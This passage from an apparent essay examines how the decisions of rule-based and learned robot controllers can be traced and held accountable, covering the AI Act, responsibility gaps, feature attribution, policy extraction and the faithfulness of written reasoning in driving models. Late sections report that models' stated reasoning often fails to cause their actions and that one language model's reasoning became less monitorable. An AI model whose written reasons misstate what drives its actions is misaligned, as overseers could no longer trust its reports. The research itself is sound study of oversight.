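| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | material for interpreting the output | instructions, known limits and a way to intervene | yes, with suitable instructions and controls |
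| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | the rule-set version in use | records of uploads and interventions | yes |
| Machinery Regulation, "self-evolving" systems | data on each safety decision | a display or message that tells operators what the machine will do and why | probably for recording, less clearly for the "why" |
| Product Liability Directive | evidence that a court can follow | evidence of what was really there | yes, but with more risk of a presumed defect |
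| UN Regulation No. 157 | reasons and software version | the prescribed events in a car's recorder | yes |
| IEEE 7001, investigators | reasons for decisions (level 4) | a standard log format (level 3) | up to level 3, and level 4 is doubtful |

The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, describes how the developers of a learned model could meet Article 12. They log its inputs when it runs, give each dataset a unique identifier, and record training runs so that they can reconstruct how they produced the model. An engineer could then trace a bad output back to the data behind the model. The developers would have a long and useful record, but they would still be unable to give a reason for any particular action.

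*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of oversight. This reading goes further than Article 12's wording requires. If a court or regulator adopted it, a rule trace would not be enough either. The warehouse log records that R2 slowed the robot, but not whether a supervisor had seen a warning or knew she was supposed to respond to one.

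A learned policy has most difficulty with Level 4 of IEEE 7001. The draft's definition requires information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the action. A developer could have a second network log a reason for each action, such as "slowing because a person is near", but that network could write the same sentence even if the policy had slowed for a shadow on the floor. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafting group discussed whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but not understand how it behaves as a whole. They note that this may be the case for a deep neural network.

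## Does traceability make someone accountable?

A company can keep a perfect log of its robot's decisions and never have to answer for any of them. Accountability also requires people who must answer, and others with the power to question and penalise them. There is still an argument that a rule trace leads to accountability:

1. To hold someone to account for what a robot did, one must be able to find out why it happened.
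2. A rule trace shows why it happened.
3. Each rule has an identifiable author or approver.
4. So it is possible to hold someone to account.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three have exceptions.

### Accountability without a reason

Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, call the ability to trace decisions critical for assigning accountability when robots affect people's health or safety. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, without transparency it is very difficult to tell who is responsible when a robot behaves unexpectedly. After the warehouse robot hit the crouching worker, the supplier of the detector, the people who wrote the rules and the contractor who serviced the brakes could each have blamed the others. The log and the security footage together pointed to the detector.

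Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives a more general reason for the first premise. He argues that it is difficult to hold anyone accountable without showing that they caused the outcome or were morally at fault for it.

The law can make people pay for harm without establishing why it happened. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they locked the cage, and no court has to establish why the tiger attacked. Product liability is similar in that the victim must show a defect but not carelessness. A legislature could make warehouse companies pay for every injury their robots cause, and victims would be compensated even if nobody read the robot's log.

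Strict liability determines who pays, but not who was to blame or what to repair. A company could compensate an injured worker without learning that its robot's detector misses people who crouch, though the prospect of paying again would give it a reason to find out. An inspector could also penalise a company for using a robot whose actions it can't explain. That would hold the company accountable for its decision to use the robot, regardless of why the robot acted as it did.

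*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that when software makes decisions such as granting visas or selecting taxpayers for audit, disclosing its source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it treats people fairly. Even experts may be unable to predict from the code what a program will do, and the published code may not be the code that ran. Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a decision while keeping others secret.

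For example, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment to its rules, which is a short code that hides the rules but makes any later change to them detectable. The agency can then prove that a particular decision followed from those rules, still without revealing them. In a blog post also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), the researchers call the property they want to establish procedural regularity, meaning that "decisions are made under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

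A warehouse inspector could use such a proof to confirm that version 3.2 of the rules was in force and had selected R2. She would have to see the 2 m figure to judge whether it was a reasonable distance at which to slow down. Inspectors can therefore check that a company followed its own procedure while its rules stay secret, but they can't ask it to defend the content of a rule they haven't seen.

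### The double-standard debate

Human decisions are often opaque, yet we hold people accountable for them. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of AI hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may be swayed within seconds by an applicant's clothes and then give a respectable reason that he sincerely believes. The paper also cites evidence that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but think that demanding the inner workings of a neural network goes too far. They think machines should give the kind of reasons people give each other, in terms of beliefs and desires.

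In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than humans in two kinds of situation. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues attribute people's use of a double standard to a mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

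Accountability is a reason to require traceability from robots even though we don't require it from people. If a driver hits someone, a court can question her and take away her licence, and she may feel guilty and drive more carefully, even if nobody ever learns what she was thinking. She can be held accountable without a trace of her reasoning because she is both the person who acted and the one who answers for it. A robot can't answer for what it does, so other people have to. They were probably not watching when it acted, and without a record they may not know what they are answering for.

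Rule-based robots can also meet the standard Zerilli and colleagues prefer. The trace of a BDI agent already contains its beliefs and goals, and these determined its choice, unlike the loan officer's stated reason.

### What the trace leaves out

A rule trace shows causes only within the controller, so it could not explain why the detector missed the worker. It also does not justify the rule, because it shows only whether the system followed its rules, which Kroll distinguishes from whether they are the right rules. Similarly, Dennis and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the language they used to write their robot's ethical rules relies on someone else having already decided on suitable priorities. A manager who has to defend R2 therefore needs the risk assessment and the approval record as well as the log.

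The manufacturer may also refuse to show anyone the trace. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* expects that lawyers and expert witnesses will need to understand how a robot makes ethical decisions, and that manufacturers may treat this information as proprietary. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including lost privacy, lost competitive advantage and people gaming the system. All three apply in the warehouse, where the camera images show workers, a competitor could copy the rules, and anyone who knew R2's threshold could hold up a robot by standing 1.9 m away. Although these are good reasons not to publish the log, they are weak reasons to withhold it from an inspector who is bound by confidentiality.

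Publishing the log might not achieve much. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. If every warehouse worker could read the log, they could complain about R2, but they would still need an inspector, a court or a strong union to make the company change it.

### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

The clearest advantage of written rules is that it is easier to find out who is responsible for them. R2 exists because a person decided that robots should slow down near people, and good requirement links show who approved the rule and when.

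In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control its behaviour. If a machine keeps changing its own behaviour as it learns, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can do this, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

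Someone who approves R2 can work out what it requires at each distance, so the gap doesn't arise for the rule. It could arise for the detector, especially if the detector continued to learn in use. But the gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggested. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that software makes important decisions inscrutable, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. People also choose to deploy learned controllers. A dog owner can't predict everything her dog will do, but she can still be at fault for letting it off the lead beside a playground. Similarly, a company that deploys a learned controller can answer for testing it badly or using it in the wrong place. With written rules, a critic can ask more specific questions, such as why R2 uses 2 m.

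### Many hands and the nearest operator

Even a fault that investigators can trace to one piece of code may have no single author. Kroll describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine that wasn't needed after liftoff tried to convert a number too large for its new 16-bit format, and crashed. The backup and the main system ran the same code, so both failed. The guidance software then received bad data and turned the rocket so sharply that it broke up and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million.

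The inquiry board could explain the failure in detail, yet nobody held any individual or part of the development team directly responsible. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could all have exposed the fault, but each group had concentrated on its own part of the project. This is known as the problem of many hands. Kroll notes that the European Space Agency was still responsible as an organisation and could change its engineering practices. He also suggests that organisations can make particular leaders responsible in advance, which would give them a reason to look for faults that fall between teams.

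R2 could easily have as many contributors. A safety consultant might recommend slowing near people, the manufacturer might choose a threshold of 2 m, a supplier might provide the detector, and an installer might adjust the threshold for narrow aisles. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which children make a game of forcing driverless cars to slow down, until annoyed passengers get the safeguard disabled. A warehouse manager whose robots keep slowing down for workers might likewise lower the threshold to 1 m.

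Letting users change settings may transfer responsibility to them. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, discusses cars with an adjustable "ethics setting", which could, for instance, tell the car to value its owner's life above all others. He points out that if such a setting relieves the manufacturer of responsibility, the user may be left solely responsible. That would be harsh on a customer who had kept the default, and it would let the manufacturer avoid responsibility for dangerous options it could have removed.

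Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. In the Tempe case, the NTSB's detailed reconstruction of what the software had done exposed several of Uber's design choices, including the one-second delay before braking, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blaming her had some basis, because she had failed to watch the road.

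### The tracing condition

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a "tracing" condition that requires more than recording a person's name beside a rule. The outcome of a system's operation must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand what the system does and how it might affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

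A company can have excellent paperwork and still have no one who both understands the robot's rules and accepts responsibility for what it does. Suppose an engineer understands all five warehouse rules but thinks that answering for accidents is her manager's job. The manager has signed the approval and accepts responsibility, but doesn't know what the robot does when its battery runs low beside a busy packing station. The log shows that R2 was the rule applied, and the paperwork shows that the manager approved it, but neither person meets both conditions. The company could correct this by having the engineer show the manager, before he signs, the counterexample in which the robot never charges.

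### Missions that people test first

A project at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows how an organisation could produce an approver who meets the condition. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) respond partly to critics of autonomous weapons, who argue that when a machine makes a lethal decision without human oversight, neither the commander, the operator nor the manufacturer can be held accountable. Their control software for underwater vehicles is layered like a submarine's crew, and the top level selects the next goal as a commanding officer would.

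The mission orders at the top level are short enough to read in a minute:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search Area A | go to goal 2 | go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from Area A | go to goal 3 | go to the recovery position |
| 3. Search Area B | go to goal 4 | go to goal 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in Area C | go to the recovery position | go to the recovery position |

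Before a vehicle receives these orders, a person can execute them at a keyboard. A program prints a command such as "Search Area A!" and asks whether the search succeeded. The person answers yes or no, and the program prints the next command. Because the orders contain no loops, a tester can try all 18 combinations of answers, including whether the vehicle reaches the recovery position at the end. A senior mission specialist then approves the orders, and robot specialists translate them for the vehicle. Brutzman and colleagues argue that the mission specialist can then reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors in the orders.

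The tests can also show what the orders leave out. In one published run, the vehicle fails to get its sample, returns to base without searching Area B, and the program prints "Mission succeeded". That result follows from the orders, but a commander might not consider it a success. An approver who has seen the output can change the orders or accept them knowing that this can happen.

The researchers added ethical constraints in the same form. Before each task, the program checks whether the task can be carried out ethically, and if not, treats it as failed. A person supplies the answer in a test, but the vehicle's sensors may have to supply it at sea, so the check must be something sensors can determine, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. If the vehicle encounters a legal or moral problem, its program can abort the mission or refer the decision to a human commander.

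The mission specialist's accountability therefore covers the orders but not everything the vehicle does. If the sonar software reports that an area is clear when a diver is there, the specialist's 18 tests would not have exposed the fault, and someone else has to answer for the sonar. The setting is also unusually favourable, as Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge, because few civilians are underwater. They tested missions in simulation, and they cite no court that has accepted their claim about legal accountability.

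### One changed line

Rules that are easy for an approver to read can also be easy for someone else to change. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two NAO humanoids. One stood in for a human and had to choose between two buttons without information about which was correct. The other had this information, and about once a second it predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. The stand-in always followed its advice.

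Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the scoring formula in an earlier version of the paper. For the human and the robot separately, the program calculates

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away from it. One line of code then determines whose score counts:

| Robot | Score it maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
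| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | the human's | does nothing | points to the correct button |
| Competitive | its own | goes to the correct button and blocks the human | goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | minus the human's | points to the wrong button | does nothing |

The researchers turned the helpful robot into a harmful one just by adding a minus sign. The harmful robot's trace would be as accurate as the helpful robot's, and would show that it had correctly chosen the action with the highest score.

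Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit customers, a user or support engineer might choose harmful settings, or a hacker might alter the rules of a whole fleet. They argue that explicit ethical rules make robots uniquely vulnerable to hacking because an attacker has to change so little. The experiment didn't compare their vulnerability with that of other robots. An attacker could also reverse the reward used to train a learned policy, but would then have to retrain it. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

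Access control can reduce some of these dangers. The manufacturer can make the ethical settings inaccessible to users and support engineers, encrypt the rules, and have the robot check them against a secure server. In the 2018 paper's proposal, a robot that failed this check would keep running without its ethical rules, whereas the 2016 version would have disabled it. Disabling the robot is clearly better in the warehouse, because without R1 and R2 it would drive past people at full speed. Neither version would stop an attacker who had stolen the keys.

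The same controls can help establish who changed a rule. If the robot accepts a new rule set only when two authorised people have digitally signed it, and the log records the rule set's version, an investigator can find out who approved a threshold of 0.2 m. If someone signed with a stolen key, the investigator would identify an innocent person, so the company also needs a record of who used each key and from where. Signatures do not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, which can sign any rules it likes. If the manufacturer had lodged a cryptographic commitment to the approved rules with a regulator, the regulator could at least detect that the robot's rules had changed since it approved them.

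### The conclusion that survives

An outsider with the power to demand answers can use a trace to hold someone to account for a robot's rules if they can obtain it and check that it is authentic. The version number in the trace must also lead to a person who understood the rules, knew they would have to answer for them, and had the authority to change or reject them. That person and their employer can then answer for choosing 2 m in R2 or ranking R2 above R3. They can answer for a false detection only if they also chose or approved the detector. Otherwise the investigator has to look for whoever did, with only the detector's version number in the rule trace to start from.

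## What can be traced in a learned policy

The version number of a trained network leads to a file of weights, which an engineer can use to rerun a past decision. Suppose a learned policy sets the warehouse robot's speed directly from camera images, and the robot slows down as a worker approaches. If the company kept the weights, the images and the software, the engineer can run the network again and get the same speed command. If the policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action, she also needs the random seed used to generate them. Even then, the result may not match exactly, because graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

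The causes of the slowdown are therefore on record. The engineer can even test whether the robot would have slowed down without the worker by painting the worker out of the image and running the network again. But between the image and the speed command, the network has only layers of unlabelled numbers, with no intermediate step that a person can read as a reason and check against a norm. The rule-based controller has two such steps, the belief "nearest person 1.6 m" and the guard "nearer than 2 m", and an inspector can compare both with the requirement to slow down near people.

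The inspector can still check the outcome, which is whether the robot slowed whenever somebody was near. But suppose everyone in the training recordings wore an orange vest, and the policy learned to slow down for orange vests. The robot would pass this check until somebody came near without one. The rerun would contain the real cause of every slowdown, but in a form the inspector couldn't read.

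### Opacity and size

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret, most people can't read code, and a machine-learning system may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access can't follow it. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an outside expert can make up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps much with scale and complexity.

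Zachary Lipton proposed a useful test for scale in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is "simulatable" if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The following table applies both ideas to three controllers that choose a speed from the distance to the nearest person, the battery level and whether there is an order:

| Controller | Could the company keep it secret? | Expertise needed | Working out one decision by hand |
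| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 rules | yes | almost none | under a minute |
| 10,000 rules | yes | little for one rule, a lot for the whole set | nearly 3 hours, at one guard per second |
| Network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden units and 1 output | yes | simple arithmetic | a few minutes, for 16 multiplications |

A model passes Lipton's test of transparency if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. A small network can pass this test while a set of 10,000 rules fails it, so a rule set can be too large to be transparent. Digital's XCON, with six thousand rules, was approaching that size. Lipton thought that long rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a compact network.

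An engineer can still trace any single decision of the 10,000-rule controller through its log, but she has difficulty predicting what the whole set will do in a new situation. With the small network, she can calculate any decision by hand, plot the speed against the distance, and even prove limits on the output. But being able to simulate the network doesn't give her reasons for its decisions, because a value of 0.7 in the third hidden unit isn't a reason for anything.

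A vision-language-action model offers neither. If it has three billion weights, a person doing one multiplication per weight, at one per second, would need 95 years to calculate a single command.

### Scoring parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. LIME, a widely used method, divides an image into patches, blanks out random combinations of them and runs the policy on each altered image. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the speed from the patches that remain, giving more weight to the images most like the original. A patch with a large coefficient is presumably important.

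SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine adding the parts of the image one at a time and noting how much the speed changes as each arrives. A part's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores always add up to the total change, but they can conceal differences that matter for safety. Consider two policies that react to an orange vest and a human shape:

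| In the image | Speed under policy A | Speed under policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Vest only | 0.3 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Human shape only | 0.3 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Both | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

When a worker in a vest approaches, SHAP assigns −0.45 m/s each to the vest and the shape under both policies. Under policy A, whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole drop of 0.9 m/s and the other for none, so each averages 0.45. Under policy B, each feature always accounts for 0.45. An engineer who saw only the scores couldn't tell that the robot would pass the visitor in the grey coat more than twice as fast under policy B as under policy A.

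To make a basic saliency map, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA used a related method in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), and their map highlighted features such as lane markings and other cars. To test the map, they shifted the highlighted pixels sideways, which changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the other pixels had much less effect.

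A saliency map can look convincing and reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods hardly changed. Those maps mostly showed the edges of objects in the picture.

Accident investigators have a further difficulty because they usually need to explain a sequence of decisions. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, objects that LIME and SHAP explain individual outputs and leave no record that connects them. Temel rates LIME at 25 to 30% for tracing decisions to sensor evidence, against 98.6% for a framework that logs beliefs and alternatives. The comparison is weak because the LIME figure is an estimate and the 98.6% comes from a simulation whose failure rates Temel chose. The objection seems right, though an engineer could run LIME on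 every stored image to get a sequence of highlighted patches. If the vest was highlighted in every image, she still wouldn't know whether the colour, the reflective strips or the person inside had slowed the robot.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Instead of explaining a network, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, such as "is the nearest person closer than 2 m?", that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the best-known method, VIPER:

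1. Train a network by trial and error until it performs well. The network also learns to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after it.
2. Let the latest tree control the robot, and record the situations that arise. In the first round, the network is in control because there is no tree yet.
3. Look up what the network would have done in each situation, and add the answers to a growing dataset.
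4. Draw a sample from the dataset that favours situations in which a mistake is costly, and fit a new tree to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the best tree.

Step 2 is important because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn how to recover from them. For step 4, *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a situation s as

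w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network and the second term is the value of the worst available action. In an empty aisle, the network's choice might be worth 10 and the worst action 9, so the weight is 1. With a worker 0.4 m ahead, the worst action might be worth −90, which gives a weight of 100. The second situation is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample, and the tree spends its limited number of questions where they matter.

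Bastani and colleagues' trees performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a moving cart and at versions of the video game Pong, and the researchers could prove properties of the trees. But these tasks have only a few labelled inputs, such as the position of the ball. A tree that worked from the warehouse robot's camera images would have to test the brightness of individual pixels, and the inspector would learn nothing from those tests.

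Even with labelled inputs, the tree may copy the network poorly, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that it then performs badly. A larger tree can copy more but is harder to read. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one can always compute the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but deep trees fail Lipton's test. Such trees resemble the controller with 10,000 rules. Some of that size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

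The effect of a mismatch between the tree and the network depends on which one controls the robot. If the tree does, its trace is exact, and the company accepts any loss of performance. If the network does and the tree only explains it, the explanation is false whenever they disagree. At ten decisions a second, a tree that matched the network in 98% of cycles would give a false explanation about once every five seconds. The robot could log both outputs and discard the explanation when they differ, but the remaining explanations could still be wrong, because two controllers can issue the same command for different reasons. For example, the tree might slow the robot because a person is within 2 m, while the network slows it because of the vest.

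### Reading and changing internal features

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from them, such as what kind of instruction the robot received. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used probes on five vision-language-action models and could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But the robots often didn't follow the instruction. When the researchers instructed π0.5, a successor to π0, not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 simulated runs. An investigator with a log of the probe's output could tell that the instruction had reached the network, but might wrongly assume that it had affected the action.

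To find out which internal numbers affect the action, researchers have to change them and see what happens. Grant and colleagues recorded these numbers while a robot did one task, then inserted them while the robot was given a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 reproduced the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, but two other models did so 52% and 57% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

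The inserted numbers evidently encoded a location rather than an idea such as "pick up the cup". Grant and colleagues think this explains why these models often fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres. Without the inserted numbers, however, the same arm reached for the object in its new position. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the numbers encode than of how much the arm depends on recorded locations in ordinary use.

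Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for internal features with readable meanings. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed pattern to the calculation, and the researchers looked up which words that pattern made more likely. They grouped neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "fast" and forced a group to be active. In simulation, forcing the "fast" groups to be active produced movements about 28% larger on average than doing the same with the "slow" groups.

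On a real arm, the "low" neurons lowered the path the arm took while carrying a toy penguin. The "slow" neurons produced slower commands, but in that test the arm ran only the unaltered commands, and the researchers compared the slower ones with them without running them. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. The researchers warn that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a pattern's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time.

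Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for features that each have one meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the policy's internal numbers as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, probably because several features carried the same information. One autoencoder for π0.5 averaged the numbers over all the steps in a chunk of actions. It reproduced over 95% of their variation, yet when the researchers replaced the original numbers with its output, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it.

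The warehouse company could try to build something like a trace from this research. Its engineers would look for a feature that is active when a person is near, suppress it to check that the robot then stops slowing down, and log its activity in every cycle. An entry with that feature active would be better evidence than a highlighted patch. But other features might also slow the robot, and the engineers would have to repeat the work whenever they retrained the policy.

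### Written reasoning

Some current robot and driving models generate a short text before they act, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and the car will slow down. This text resembles the intermediate step that other learned policies lack, and an inspector can compare it with a norm. It is useful as a trace only if it matches what the robot does and describes what caused that action.

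*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) add that reasoning can be useful without being faithful, since writing it out may improve a model's driving even if the text doesn't reflect how the model selects its actions.

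Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models for both matching and causation. To test causation, they edited the text a model had written, left the camera images unchanged, and measured how far the planned path moved. A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. To test matching, they took the cases in which the unedited text announced a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the path ended. Three of the models ran on the same set of real driving events:

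| Model | Path change when the text is deleted | Path change when the decision in the text is altered | Path change when the cameras are blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, and on a second dataset it did so in 187 of 202 cases. Yet deleting the text changed the path more than altering the decision stated in it. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions, so the text could describe the manoeuvre well without explaining its cause well. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more to the content of its text, although the effect was still only a fifth of that of blanking the cameras. But the direction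 stated in the text predicted the path no better than chance. The fourth model, ORION, responded no more to an altered decision than to a paraphrase.

The result on direction may exaggerate the mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane will still end up to the right if the road bends right, and Alpamayo's texts often describe small moves like this. A better measure would compare the path with the centre of the lane.

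The researchers also erased an object that the text had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the models again. The new texts never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that they depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed about the same.

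Developers can train a model to be more consistent. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that extra training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check five links, including whether the text fits the image and whether the path fits the text. Using Pinocchio's ratings as a reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs on German roads from 28% to 61%. Training on path accuracy alone raised it to 43%, with path errors about 4% smaller. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

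The researchers acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent account and still compute its action by a route that bypasses the text. They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, and counted how often a model's text and path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other. Their model did so in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%). The 1.6-fold improvement described in the paper is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

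Written reasoning sometimes affects what a learned policy does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that when a simulated robot arm was given an instruction naming the wrong object, giving it correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost. They chose tasks in which the scene alone didn't reveal the goal, so the arm had to rely on words. A car can infer most of what it should do from images, which may be why the text matters less in driving.

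A model that relies on its written reasoning today may not do so after further training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. This evidence is about language models, but many robot models are built on similar networks.

An investigator should therefore treat a logged text as a hypothesis. If the warehouse robot's log contains "slowing because a worker is near", the engineer can test that claim by erasing the worker from the stored images, leaving only the vest, and running the policy again with the stored weights. If the robot still slows down, the text was wrong or at least incomplete. Each test covers one action and takes some effort, whereas the rule-based controller records the reason for every action as it happens.

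### Interpretable models and tested reliability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong, and the user can't easily tell when. She would rather developers build models that people can understand from the start.

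Rudin argues that interpretable models are often no less accurate than other models, contrary to the usual objection, which Farooq and Iqbal call a "perceived trade-off". Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe a conference audience being asked whether they would rather have a surgeon who can explain everything but has a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot that can't answer questions but has a 2% chance. Almost everyone chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the audience should also have been offered an interpretable robot that was just as safe.

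That is a fair objection if such a robot exists. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data whose columns already have a meaning, such as a person's age, and her argument applies well to the warehouse robot's choice of speed once the robot has a distance and a battery level. Her argument is weaker for camera images, where nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a person. When the third option is missing, the audience's choice seems right to me from a patient's point of view, because a 2% risk is better than a 15% risk whether or not anyone can explain the robot's decisions.

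In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective.

Testing on that scale is possible for robots, though demanding. To be 95% confident that a robot hits someone in fewer than one in a million encounters, a company needs about three million encounters without a collision. A hundred robots that each pass people 500 times a day would take 60 days to reach that number. Retraining the policy produces a different controller, so the count starts again. The result also holds only for encounters like those in the test. A test in which everyone in the warehouse wore an orange vest provides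 very little evidence about whether the robot would hit a visitor in a grey coat.

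## Rules around learned policies, and what rules cost

A company that insists on written rules may have to accept a robot that performs worse. Researchers have measured this drop in performance most thoroughly in self-driving, where they can test rule-based and learned planners in the same simulated traffic.

### Scores on nuPlan

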